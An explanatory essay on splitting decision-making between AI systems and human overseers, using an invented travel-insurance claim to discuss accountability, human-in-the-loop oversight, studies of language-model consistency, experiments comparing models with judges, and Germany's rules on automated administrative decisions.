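# Splitting responsibility between AI systems and human overseers

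## What does it mean to split responsibility between an AI system and its overseers?

Under layered accountability, an AI system does part of the work, named people oversee it, and the organisation answers for whether that oversight is adequate. The system usually applies rules, checking the facts of a case against conditions fixed in advance so that similar cases get similar results. People handle the parts that require judgement and watch the system for mistakes. Public agencies, insurers, hospitals and carmakers use versions of this arrangement, and companies now extend it to AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

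IBM took a stricter view in a 1979 training manual, quoted in *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025): "A computer can never be held accountable". The manual concluded that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. Supporters of layered accountability can accept the premise but still let a computer settle some questions, as long as a person or an organisation has to answer for the result. Whether this works depends on who has to answer, for which part, and to whom.

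### A claims office

Suppose a customer claims £900 from a travel insurer for a laptop that disappeared from a café in Lisbon. An AI system reads the form and attachments and checks that the policy was in force on the day of the theft, that £900 is within the limit for a single item, and that the file includes a police report and proof of purchase. A claims handler then reads the customer's account. He says he left the bag under his chair for two minutes while he went to the counter to pay. The policy covers theft only if the customer acted reasonably, so the handler has to judge whether he did. She can also overturn the system's findings before she signs off the claim.

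The head of claims, not the handler, decides how many claims the handler must close in a day and whether she needs a supervisor's permission to overturn a finding. The head of claims is also accountable for whether handlers have the time and authority to review properly.

The office is invented, but Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) describes several real ones like it in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). At Bank of Singapore, an AI system reads tax submissions, property documents and dividend statements and drafts a memo on where a client's wealth came from. The bank wanted more consistent analysis and less manual drafting. The system has no authority to make decisions, and designated reviewers validate and approve its output. The insurer's system has more authority, because its finding on dates and limits stands unless a handler overturns it.

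### Performing, responsible, accountable, liable

The word "responsible" is too broad. In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed this with a story about a drunken sea captain, and Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* uses the story to separate four senses of the word. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because his role carried that duty. He maintained that winter storms were responsible for the wreck, meaning they caused it. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning he was sane. The courts found him responsible for the loss of life and property, meaning he was liable. Hart called these role, causal, capacity and liability responsibility.

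For an AI system and its overseers, a slightly different division is more useful, one that separates the work, the duty, and accountability for that duty.

Performing a task means only carrying it out. Suppose the system reads a police report dated 3/4 as 4 March when the Lisbon officer meant 3 April. Because the policy began on 1 April, the system marks the claim for rejection. Its misreading caused the rejection, as a storm can cause a wreck, but that doesn't establish that anyone had a duty or is to blame.

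Being responsible for a task means having a duty to do it. People say that the AI system is "responsible for" the date check, which is harmless if they mean only that the insurer has assigned it the check. The handler has what Hart calls role-responsibility, because her job obliges her to judge the customer's conduct and review the system's findings.

Accountability has a narrower meaning than everyday speech or corporate reports suggest. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article about the European Union, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, which can be a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These consequences can be informal. Many ombudsmen, for example, secure redress without the power to impose sanctions. By this definition,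 an insurer that publishes its rejection rates every month is transparent, but it is not accountable for them unless a particular body can question it about them.

The confusion over "accountability" arises partly because some languages, including French, German, Dutch and Japanese, have no exact equivalent of the word as distinct from "responsibility". But it also persists in research written in English. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies related to accountability in applications of large language models and found that researchers treat accountability as interchangeable with transparency, explainability or liability.

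It is unclear whether the AI system itself could be the actor in Bovens's definition. A language model will produce reasons for a rejected claim on request, which resembles the first part of the definition. It is much harder to say what it would mean for a model to face consequences, and philosophers dispute whether a machine could ever be answerable.

Legal liability, finally, determines who must pay or otherwise put things right. If the claim was valid, the insurer owes the customer the money under the contract, whether a person or the AI system misread the date. Liability can arise without fault. In Johnson's example, a company must compensate people for a defective product even though it did everything possible to make the product safe.

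The table shows who holds what in the claims office.

| | The date check | The judgement of reasonable care | Time and authority for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performs it | AI system | Handler | Head of claims |
| Has the duty to get it right | Handler, as reviewer | Handler | Head of claims |
| Must explain and may face consequences | Handler, to her manager | Handler, to her manager | Head of claims, to the board |
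| Is liable to the customer | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |

The date check differs from the other columns because one party does the work and another has the duty to get it right. Johnson gives three conditions under which people typically consider someone blameworthy: the person could understand and control their behaviour, did something they were not supposed to do, and thereby caused the harm. Suppose handlers get forty seconds per file, too little time to open the police report, and one of them misses the swapped date. She is a capable adult, and her omission helped to cause the rejection, but she may not have failed in her duty. If neither she nor anyone else did, the harm falls into what philosophers call a responsibility gap. If the insurer blames her anyway, she is in what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, because she could barely control the failure.

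### Rules, standards and discretion

The insurer gave the dates to the system and the café to a person because the two instructions differ in form.

"Claims must arrive within 31 days of the customer's return" is a rule. Two people who agree on the dates will reach the same answer, and a program given those dates will produce it too.

"The customer must take reasonable care of his belongings" is a standard. It names a quality, and someone has to work out what reasonable care requires in a café, on a beach, or with a laptop rather than a paperback. Two careful handlers might disagree about the two minutes at the counter, but the standard still binds them. A handler who concludes that the customer took reasonable care can't refuse the claim because she finds him irritating.

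Discretion is a decision-maker's authority to choose between lawful outcomes based on the individual case. Suppose the insurer's manual lets handlers accept a late claim when they think it is fair. A customer files on day 33, after a week in hospital. The handler may accept or refuse the claim without breaking the manual's rules.

The insurer can move these boundaries. It could replace "reasonable care" with "no cover for items more than two metres from the customer" and leave the whole question to the AI system. The Lisbon claim would then fail, while a claim from a traveller who fell asleep on a station bench with a camera beside him would pass. Applying rules also involves small judgements, such as whether a bank statement counts as proof of purchase. Whoever configures the system has to settle this before it can check any files, and may not notice that they have made a decision about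 customers. So giving rules to the machine and judgement to people is the result of choices somebody at the insurer made, and someone needs to be responsible for those choices too.

### In, on and over the loop

Another choice is how closely a person follows the system's work. Engineers and regulators describe this in terms of a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in a case, produces a result and moves to the next.

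A human in the loop approves each case before it takes effect. In the claims office described so far, a handler signs off every claim. A human on the loop monitors the system while it acts and steps in when something looks wrong. The insurer might let the system pay claims under £200 immediately, while a handler watches the payments and can stop any of them. A human over the loop sets the goals and reviews totals. The head of claims chooses the £200 limit and reads the monthly counts of rejections, appeals and reversals, without opening individual files.

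One office can use all of these together, and has good reason to, because each position exposes different mistakes. A handler who opens the police report can catch one swapped date. She sees only a few Portuguese reports, so she is unlikely to notice that the system swaps the dates on most of them, but the monthly totals might show an unusual number of rejections from Lisbon.

Sources use the labels differently. In its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), Singapore's privacy regulator, the PDPC, treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as the same thing. Both mean that a person supervises the system and can take over when it meets something unexpected, such as a driver with satellite navigation who changes the route during the trip. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* applies "in the loop" broadly, to people who give guidance or correct errors as well as those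 who make the final decision.

Writers on weapons often use "human in the loop" more narrowly. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites a 2012 Human Rights Watch definition under which a robot with a human in the loop selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. DiNapoli notes that the phrase has also entered US nuclear policy. According to *Principles into Practice*, a guide to the ethics of military AI, many people who use the phrase never specify which loop they mean. The insurer's handler, for example, is in the loop that pays claims but outside the one in which engineers update the system that reads the dates.

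An organisation that reports "a human in the loop" has disclosed little. Chaturvedi and colleagues found the same vagueness in the research they reviewed, where writers mention a human without specifying what that person reviews, when, with what information and with what authority.

### The layers, and the two questions

A more exact description separates the work from its supervision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It requires people who monitor the system and intervene when necessary. Because oversight is deliberate, someone has to assign it, and having a person nearby is not enough. The paper's framework has a task layer and an oversight layer. In its hospital example, the task layer consists of an AI tool that marks suspected bleeding on head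 scans and a radiologist who interprets the images. In the oversight layer, a senior radiologist audits the decisions and a safety officer monitors the tool for drift, the gradual decline in performance as conditions change.

One person can fill roles in both layers. The claims handler does part of the task when she judges the customer's behaviour, and she oversees the system when she checks its reading of the police report. The two jobs share the same time, so if the customer's story is long, the police report probably gets less attention.

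Gaube and colleagues count time, resources and clear duties among the organisational factors inside each layer. For layered accountability, it helps to treat the design and funding of oversight as a separate layer, because a different person usually controls it. PwC Singapore, another of IMDA's cases, divides the work this way for an AI application that drafts sections of internal reports. The staff who use a draft must check and approve it, and a separate "use case owner" is accountable for ensuring appropriate human oversight. The staff's role corresponds to the handler's, and the owner's to that of the head of claims. The case gives no figures on how often PwC's reviewers catch an error.

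The claims office thus has three layers: the task, its oversight, and the organisation that designs and pays for the oversight. There is often a supplier below them. If the insurer bought its system from a software company that built it on another firm's language model, the head of claims can't give orders to either company. Chaturvedi and colleagues divide the field into four layers by distance from the model, and say accountability breaks down most often at the boundary with the model's provider. The organisation using the model can do little beyond choosing a different one, negotiating the contract or relying on regulation.

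Adding overseers doesn't by itself make anyone more answerable. The consultant Guy Pearce told Bonderud that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability". When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found two formally designated overseers and a risk that responsibility would diffuse between them.

Splitting responsibility between an AI system and its overseers means settling both who decides each case and who is accountable for the design of the split. In the Lisbon laptop case, the handler decides, with the power to overturn the system on the date and the last word on the café. The design includes the choices to give the dates to the system and to set the forty seconds. If the customer complains and the insurer can name only the handler, it hasn't established who is accountable for those choices.

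## Are machines really more consistent, and people better at judgement?

The usual reason for giving the dates to the system and the café to a person is that computers are consistent and people have judgement. The American psychologist Paul Fitts turned this idea into a list in 1951, in a report he edited on air traffic control. According to the list, people are better than machines at detecting faint signals, perceiving patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts of information for long periods, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines are better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, calculating, reasoning deductively and doing many things at once.

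A designer who follows the list breaks a job into parts and gives each part to the person or the machine, whichever does it better. The machine would count the 31 days, which is repetitive deduction, and a person would decide whether two minutes at a café counter was careless, which takes judgement. Parts of the list are now out of date. For example, no insurer would now trust its staff's memory over its database. The report allowed for such changes by comparing people only with "present-day machines".

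### The case from noise

The best evidence for moving rules to machines is how differently people decide the same case. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this unwanted variation "noise" in their 2021 book of that name. In an audit at an insurance company, professionals valued identical files independently. For each pair of professionals, the researchers divided the difference between their figures by the average of the two. Executives typically expected a difference of about 10%. The median was 55% for underwriters, who set premiums, and 43% for claims adjusters. Customers don't choose their adjuster, and if two adjusters' valuations of a claim averaged £900, a 43% gap would put them about £390 apart.

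Newer studies find the same thing in other jobs. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts rated the same answers, and the average correlation between two experts was 0.158, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Haste seems to make ratings vary more. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) compared physicians' ratings with those of language models for two patients. For one patient, the median standard deviation of the physicians' ratings was 0.77 in a long visit and 1.39 in a short one, compared with 0.40 and 0.55 for the models. Research summarised in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) found that people give the same cues different weights and tend to become less consistent as the number of cues rises.

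This evidence supports only half of Fitts's division. People vary a great deal in the work the list reserves for them. If two handlers disagree about the café, "people are better at judgement" can't mean that each handler reliably finds the right answer, so a defender of the list has to argue either that both answers are acceptable or that a machine would do worse.

### Two objections to dividing work by ability

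Sidney Dekker and David Woods criticized Fitts's approach in a 2002 article, *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, whose title uses an old abbreviation for "men are better at, machines are better at". They rejected the assumption that a designer can give one task to a machine without changing the rest of a person's job. They argued that automation creates new tasks and new ways to fail, often ones the designer didn't foresee.

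In the claims office, a handler used to open the police report to find the date. While she had it open, she read what the customer had told the police and compared it with his claim form. Once the system reads the date, she has no reason to open the report. She also now has to decide when to trust the system's reading, which requires knowing that the system confuses days with months.

Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou defended the list in 2014 as a simple first approximation that is roughly right. Designers do need a starting point, and Dekker and Woods's argument doesn't suggest that the insurer should go back to counting days by hand. Their objection is more relevant to what the insurer should test. The insurer can't establish that the new arrangement works by testing the date check alone, because the handler's part of the work has changed too.

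Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied operators of industrial plants, made a different objection in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, plus the tedious job of monitoring. The operator gets little practice, yet has to take over when something has gone wrong and running the plant takes unusual skill. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated plants need more training than their predecessors. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that autonomous AI systems can create the same problem.

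There is some evidence from medicine that people lose skill after working with AI. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. The endoscopists found such a growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload might explain part of the drop.

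How far Bainbridge's argument applies depends on which cases the machine leaves to people. A handler who judges reasonable care in 20 files a day gets plenty of practice at it, but she stops reading foreign police reports and so loses practice in the skill she needs to overrule the system. Her judgement would also be at risk if the insurer automated the easy café cases and sent her three strange ones a month. Some skills can lapse safely, as mental arithmetic did once calculators were reliable, so whether the handler can safely forget how to read a police report depends on how reliable the system is.

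### Do language models treat like cases alike?

The claim that machines are consistent is truest of machines that follow fixed procedures, as Fitts's did. A rules engine, for example, is a program that applies written conditions such as "reject if more than 31 days have passed". Given the same two dates, it returns the same result however the customer's message is worded. That result can still be wrong if the condition or either date is wrong.

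A language model takes in the text of the policy, the form and the police report and generates a likely continuation, usually with some randomness. Anything in the input can change the output, including the wording and the order of the documents. Many systems use a model to extract the dates and a rules engine to compare them. If the insurer's system works this way, the rules engine did the arithmetic on the Lisbon claim correctly, but the model had misread the documents.

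The simplest test of consistency is to ask exactly the same question again, and models from 2024 did poorly on it. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) summarized 500 US appeals on which the judges had disagreed. They asked each of three models 20 times who should win each case, with the randomness setting at zero. Claude 3.5 gave inconsistent answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them, only differences in how much weight they gave to each argument.

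Later models are more consistent. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 50 medical dilemmas, ten times each. The typical model made the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the dilemmas.

Rewording also changes models' verdicts less than it used to. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and 14 open-weight models on 138 insurance scenarios. Small changes, such as asking "no or yes" instead of "yes or no", could reverse a model's verdict on whether the policy covered a loss. The five newer model families in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) each gave the same verdict on nine or ten out of ten reworded pairs, though ten pairs are too few for a precise rate. The study also tested sets of scenarios that differed only in demographic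 details. GPT-5.5's verdicts varied within two of the ten sets, or one of the ten when the model reasoned before answering.

Customers often write informally, so informal language is a useful test of consistency. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), adding a single kind of surface noise, such as social-media filler words, flipped about 2% of a GPT model's verdicts, while informal and colloquial wording flipped about 12% of a Llama model's. If the 2% rate carried over to an office handling 100,000 claims a year, writing style would change the outcome of 2,000 of them.

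The material shown alongside a request can matter more than the wording. Many systems retrieve similar past cases and show them to the model with the written policy. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this on 65 refund, warranty and claim requests that were hard for a current model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to decide. In one, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a rented flat ran out after ten minutes. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved the request three times out of six. The researchers then added three past cases with similar but weaker complaints. DeepSeek never approved the new request when the records listed those cases as refused, and approved it every time when the records listed the same three as approved.

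Across all 65 requests, switching the recorded decisions from refusal to approval raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. An instruction to ignore recorded decisions reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Yao and colleagues detected no such effect in three larger models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol, but the facts of the old cases still influenced those models. With the recorded decisions removed, all six Claude and GPT models approved a request less often beside strong past claims than beside weak ones, by 13 to 41 points. For example, a guest's complaint about having only ten minutes of hot water seems weaker beside complaints from guests who had no water at all. The researchers chose close calls, so approval rates for routine claims would probably change less. For a borderline claim, though, the result may depend on which past cases the search finds.

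Other rules can have a similar effect. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six models 500 conversations between a user and an AI assistant and asked whether the assistant had broken any of 57 rules. They also asked about each rule separately. Breaking one rule counts as breaking the set, so the two methods should agree. With two rules in the set, the methods disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of conversations, depending on the model. With all 57, they disagreed on 40% to 80%, almost always because the model was more lenient when it saw the rules together. In one conversation, the assistant told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against regulated advice when it saw that rule alone, but found no violation when it saw the full set.

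Some of those rules were vague, such as "be warm", and an insurer's date limits should cause less trouble. Still, an insurer that tests each condition separately and then gives the model the whole policy hasn't tested the task the model will actually do. Requiring a verdict on every rule before the final answer doesn't reliably help, since it made three of the six models more consistent and two less consistent.

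The insurer also can't rely on a model to decide which rules are mechanical. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) had four models sort rules by whether a program can check them. On regulatory text, their agreement scored between 0.20 and 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Consistent and wrong

Consistency is worth having only if the answers are good. *SecJev* (2026) tested small models on computer-security decisions and got the same answer 95% to 98% of the time after rewording the questions. It separately counted the cases where both answers were correct, because a model that repeats a mistake also scores as consistent. Overall accuracy, in turn, can hide inconsistency. Rewording lowered one model's accuracy from 95% to 89% on one task and raised it from 88% to 95% on another, so its overall accuracy barely changed even though individual decisions did.

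Agreement between models is weak evidence as well. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), models that applied the same written policy mostly reached the same decisions, but 36.7% of the policy's rules never appeared among the reasons they gave. The agreement doesn't show whether the models overlooked those rules or no post broke them.

A tired handler who misreads a date harms one customer, but a system that swaps days and months harms every customer whose report has an ambiguous date until somebody notices. However, the system's fault leaves a pattern in the rejection figures, and one correction fixes it everywhere, whereas retraining 40 handlers is slow and uncertain. Whether the easier correction outweighs the wider harm depends mostly on how soon someone checks.

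### Judges and language models on the same cases

Law is a good place to test Fitts's claim that people are better at judgement, because judges are experienced and judging is their whole job. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run with 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. Each participant decided an appeal by a military commander convicted of aiding war crimes. The experimenters varied whether an earlier decision favoured upholding the conviction, and whether the commander was remorseful or had mocked the tribunal. Only the earlier decision was supposed to matter. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times.

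GPT-4o and the students mostly followed the earlier decision and ignored the commander's character. The judges did roughly the reverse. When the commander was remorseful and the earlier decision favoured upholding his conviction, GPT-4o upheld it every time, while the judges upheld it only 40% of the time. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Posner and Saran also tried 14 other combinations of model and setting, and in 12 of them the model's decisions were more like the students' than the judges'. Several newer models did respond to sympathy, however.

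Because war crimes appeals are unusual, Posner and Saran (2026) next used a car accident case in *Silicon Formalism*, one that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A driver had badly injured his passenger, and a court had valued her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would let her recover all of it, but Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000. The judge had to decide which state's law applied.

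Some judges sat in an imaginary Wyoming court, where a rule required them to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Others sat in South Dakota, where a standard made the choice depend on which state had the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The experimenters took that to be the state where both people had lived. The case therefore tested rule application and judgement on almost identical facts.

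The judges followed the law, as the experimenters defined it, 52% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each followed it in all 200 runs. Older models ranged from 92% down to 50%. GPT-4.1, one of the models at 50%, was always right under the South Dakota standard and always wrong under the Wyoming rule. It may have favoured the law of the parties' home state whatever the court's instructions, which would make it consistent but wrong in half the cases.

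The judges scored only 52%, but much of the gap may reflect a view about justice. Only 31% of them applied the cap, although the law called for it in 46% of their cases. They fell short by 8 percentage points under the rule and by 17 under the standard, as one would expect if they wanted the injured woman fully compensated and used whatever discretion the law gave them. Posner and Saran also doubt that the South Dakota answers were errors, because the standard lets a judge consider where the accident and the medical treatment took place.

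That defence doesn't help much in Wyoming, where only a third of the judges applied the rule when the accident happened in Kansas and the passenger was the more sympathetic party. Few judges saw any single version of the case, so that figure is uncertain. The judges also had 50 minutes and no clerks, and GPT-5's 200 runs are repeated answers from one decision-maker, a poor substitute for 200 judges. Even so, the experiment favours the machine on the part of the case that a rule settles.

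*Judge AI* is less conclusive about judgement than about consistency. Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o was probably the worse judge, because it decided like the students and nobody thinks students make better judges than professionals. But professionals may be better judges overall and still be wrong to acquit a commander because he is sorry.

Some judgements are predictions, which can be checked against what later happens. Posner and Saran cite a 2018 study of bail in New York, where the law told judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to return to court. A statistical model predicted this better than the judges did. By the study's estimate, using it could have cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. A judgement about reasonable care in a café can't be checked this way, because no later event will show whether the handler was right.

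Results from other professions are mixed. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a panel of models scored diagnoses more like the original experts than a second group of people did. But models can also share people's failings. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) examined assessments for disability benefits. For both experts and models, the decision to grant support was not significantly related to their ratings of how well the person functioned.

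People and models differ most clearly in how they handle disagreement. In 24 of the 50 dilemmas that Chandak and colleagues put to 25 physicians, neither option won more than 70% support. Each model tended to pick an answer and repeat it, and the models didn't waver more on the cases that divided the physicians. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found something similar in marking for the Thai bar exam. All 29 raters agreed where the regulations prescribed how to mark. On points the regulations didn't cover, the human examiners split between two coherent readings, while 22 of the 26 models were at or near the majority's reading.

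That uniformity is an improvement for customers, since the outcome no longer depends on who opens the file. But a minority reading, which might have been the better one, stops appearing in decisions where anyone could notice it. Chandak and colleagues make the related point that, in medicine, a single model used everywhere without checks would impose its own priorities on patients.

### If AI becomes better at judgement

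Any division of work by ability is provisional. If an AI system judged reasonable care better than the handlers, then under Fitts's method it would handle the café question as well as the dates. People who would still want a human to decide need a reason other than humans being better at it.

Legitimacy is one such reason. Somebody must have the authority to decide what counts as reasonable care, and being accurate doesn't confer that authority, because accuracy can only be judged once the standard is set. Li and colleagues argue that people must authorise and revise the goals of any AI system that serves them, even if machines do all the routine checking. That would let people set the standard without requiring a person to apply it. Posner and Saran go further on courts, doubting that voters would accept a machine as judge when they can't influence it through appointments.

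The right to be heard is another. A customer accused of carelessness should be able to give his side to someone whose mind it could change. A model can read his explanation and reverse its answer, so it may qualify if being heard means only that good reasons affect the result. Sceptics reply that a model's stated reasons may have nothing to do with how it reached its answer, a point Eric Posner made in an April 2026 lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. But his own experiment found the same gap in people, since the judges who were swayed by sympathy never wrote about it. A person's advantage is that others can press her about her decision. Posner said that in a close case he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

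Answerability is closely related, since it's hard to see how a model could face consequences for a bad decision. An article in Lawfare also warns that judges who rely on models to interpret legal language may hand part of their role to private companies with an interest in the outcome. But a person can answer for a decision without having made it, as the head of claims already does. Answerability requires someone who can examine the decision and reverse it. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this for courts, in which a model helps write the judgment while the judge keeps control of the decision and responsibility for it.

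If the AI really is better, keeping people in charge leads to more mistakes. If the bail study's figures are right, leaving decisions to judges means jailing some defendants whom the model would have released safely. Anyone who defends human judgement on grounds of legitimacy should say how much extra error they would accept to keep it.

Posner and Saran imagine AI resolving low-stakes disputes that turn on mechanical rules, with human judges reviewing the results. Under the three grounds, an insurer could go further and let the AI decide the café case first, as long as people set the standard, hear the customer who objects and can change the outcome. Meeting those conditions doesn't show that people would catch the AI's mistakes. Anyone who insists that a human decide from the start has to argue that some decisions about a person belong to another person, even when a machine would make them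 more accurately. That argument seems hard to defend for a £900 laptop, but much easier for a prison sentence.

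## Where does the law draw the line between rules and judgement?

An insurer can largely choose which questions it gives to a machine, but a public authority has less freedom because its power to decide comes from a statute, which may require someone to weigh the individual case. Public law is therefore the most explicit about how to divide decisions between machines and people. Germany has a general test in its code of administrative procedure, while Australia relies mainly on guidance about how to read each statute. European data protection law binds companies as well as governments, and its test depends more on what the human contributed than on the type of decision.

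### Germany's two conditions

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let authorities issue decisions with no human involvement if a legal provision allows it for that type of decision and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment".

Discretion is freedom to choose the outcome once an applicant meets the legal conditions, whereas a margin of assessment is freedom in judging whether she meets them. For example, German courts largely accept an examiner's opinion of how good an essay is, and intervene only if he broke the rules of procedure, got the facts wrong or used irrelevant criteria.

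Suppose a town's parking rules give a permit to anyone who lives in a zone and has a car registered there. This requires no judgement, so a program could issue or refuse the permit if a legal provision allowed it to. If the rules add that the town "may" give permits to other people, an official has to decide those applications.

In *Germany*, a chapter of a comparative study of automated administration, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) list four purposes of section 35a. The section confirms that fully automated administrative decisions exist in law, which is useful because some scholars thought an administrative act needed a human intention behind it. It also limits automation and serves as a warning against overusing it. It gives the choice of suitable procedures to the legislature rather than the administration, and it protects the legislature's freedom in making that choice.

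On one interpretation, German lawmakers drew the line where they did to confine automation to cases that computers could handle easily and courts could review in full. That is a sensible rationale, because a court that can replace the authority's answer with its own can completely correct a machine's mistake. When an authority has discretion, a court normally checks only whether the authority stayed within its limits, so if no official weighed the case, the court won't weigh it either.

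Authorities have made little use of the section. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give two practical examples, broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration. German lawyers also cite a much older example, the traffic light, because a red light is legally an order to everyone facing it.

Section 35a doesn't restrict software that only helps an official, so an authority can stay outside the section by having an official approve each result, even if the official barely looks at it. German law has few strong barriers to programs that prepare or recommend decisions, and these are much more common. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that officials may stop using their discretion and just accept the recommendations. This would be automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it.

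### Vague terms, guidelines and discretion with one lawful outcome

Suppose the town must refuse a permit when there is an "overriding public interest" against it. German courts can decide for themselves whether such an interest exists, so the town has no discretion and no margin of assessment. Section 35a, as worded, would let a program decide. But "overriding public interest" is at least as open to interpretation as "reasonable care" in the Lisbon laptop claim.

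Some scholars would read the section as excluding terms like this, on the grounds that algorithms can't apply them. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer regret that the section's legislative history doesn't support this reading. The scholars' reason is also out of date. It fits the fixed-step programs that German authorities mostly use, but a language model can give a reasoned answer about the public interest. In every run of Posner and Saran's car accident experiment, GPT-5 applied a vague legal standard as the experimenters intended. If the inability of algorithms to apply such terms was the only objection, only the first condition remains, that a legal provision must allow automation for that type of decision.

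Internal guidelines are a borderline case. The town might tell its staff to give a permit to every carer who visits a resident at least four times a week. Once it follows that guideline, it must treat similar carers alike under the principle of equal treatment, and its discretion starts to look like a rule. But officials must still depart from a guideline when a case is unusual. For example, an official should consider whether to give a permit to a carer who comes three times a week and stays all night, which a program that only counts visits can't do.

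Sometimes a statute says "may" but only one outcome is lawful. German lawyers call this a reduction of discretion to zero. Suppose a resident needs daily injections at home, and the only available nurse can park only where a permit is required. If a refusal would endanger the resident's life, the town has to grant the permit. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that automation may be lawful here, since the town has no choice to make. However, someone first has to recognise that only one outcome is lawful, which usually takes a close look at the facts. The exception is mainly useful when an authority can describe in advance a class of cases with only one lawful answer.

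### When an authority breaks the rule

Scholars generally think that if the town automated its residents' permits without a legal provision allowing it, the decisions would be unlawful but not void, so they would stand until someone challenged them. Since section 35a is a procedural rule, a breach may not matter if it clearly made no difference to the result. A driver from outside the zone, whom an official would also have refused, might gain nothing by proving the breach. To repair the error, the town would have to start new proceedings and make a new decision. Having an official sign the refusal afterwards wouldn't be enough.

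The consequences are more serious if a program decides a case that calls for discretion. Nobody has then made the choice that the law required, so the decision is defective in substance as well as form and may be void.

These consequences seem well matched to the harm, but section 35a binds lawmakers less than officials. More specific statutes override the Administrative Procedure Act, so a legislature could pass one that automates a discretionary decision, within the limits of the constitution and EU law. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer describe the section as mainly a limit and a caution for the legislature. The legislature may soon have a chance to reconsider the section. In June 2026, the federal government said it aimed to put a bill developing the Act before the cabinet in the last quarter of the year (Bundesregierung, 2026).

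### Looser tests in tax, social security and Bavaria

Germany has separate procedural codes for tax and social security because the ministries responsible insisted on keeping their own. Section 35a is a by-product of a 2016 tax reform that lawmakers extended to the general and social security codes.

The tax code doesn't mention discretion. It lets the tax office assess a return entirely by computer unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. Three things take a return out of the automated process:

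- The office's risk management system flags it, using confidential criteria.
- Staff pick it for a random check.
- The taxpayer asks for human attention in a special section of the return.

Social security law has a similar test. It covers administrative decisions generally, whereas the tax provision covers only tax assessment.

Section 35a sorts types of decision before any application arrives, while the tax code sorts individual files. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer consider the tax and social security tests more adaptable, because what needs an official today may not need one after the technology improves. But these tests are also vague. The tax office largely decides what counts as a reason for human attention, and taxpayers can't check confidential criteria, which is why their right to ask for an official matters.

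Outside tax law, the equivalent protection is less definite. An authority that automates decisions must consider any relevant facts a person supplies that the automated process would miss. Someone applying for a parking permit might write, for example, that her car is registered to her employer but she is its only driver. The Administrative Procedure Act and the social security code both impose this duty, but neither specifies how an applicant should ask for a person to read such a note.

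Seven German states have copied section 35a. Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022 drops the section's restrictions, including the discretion test. Instead, authorities must regularly check decision-making algorithms for "appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness". They must also offer advice, information and hearings by non-digital means, with contact details that people can easily find.

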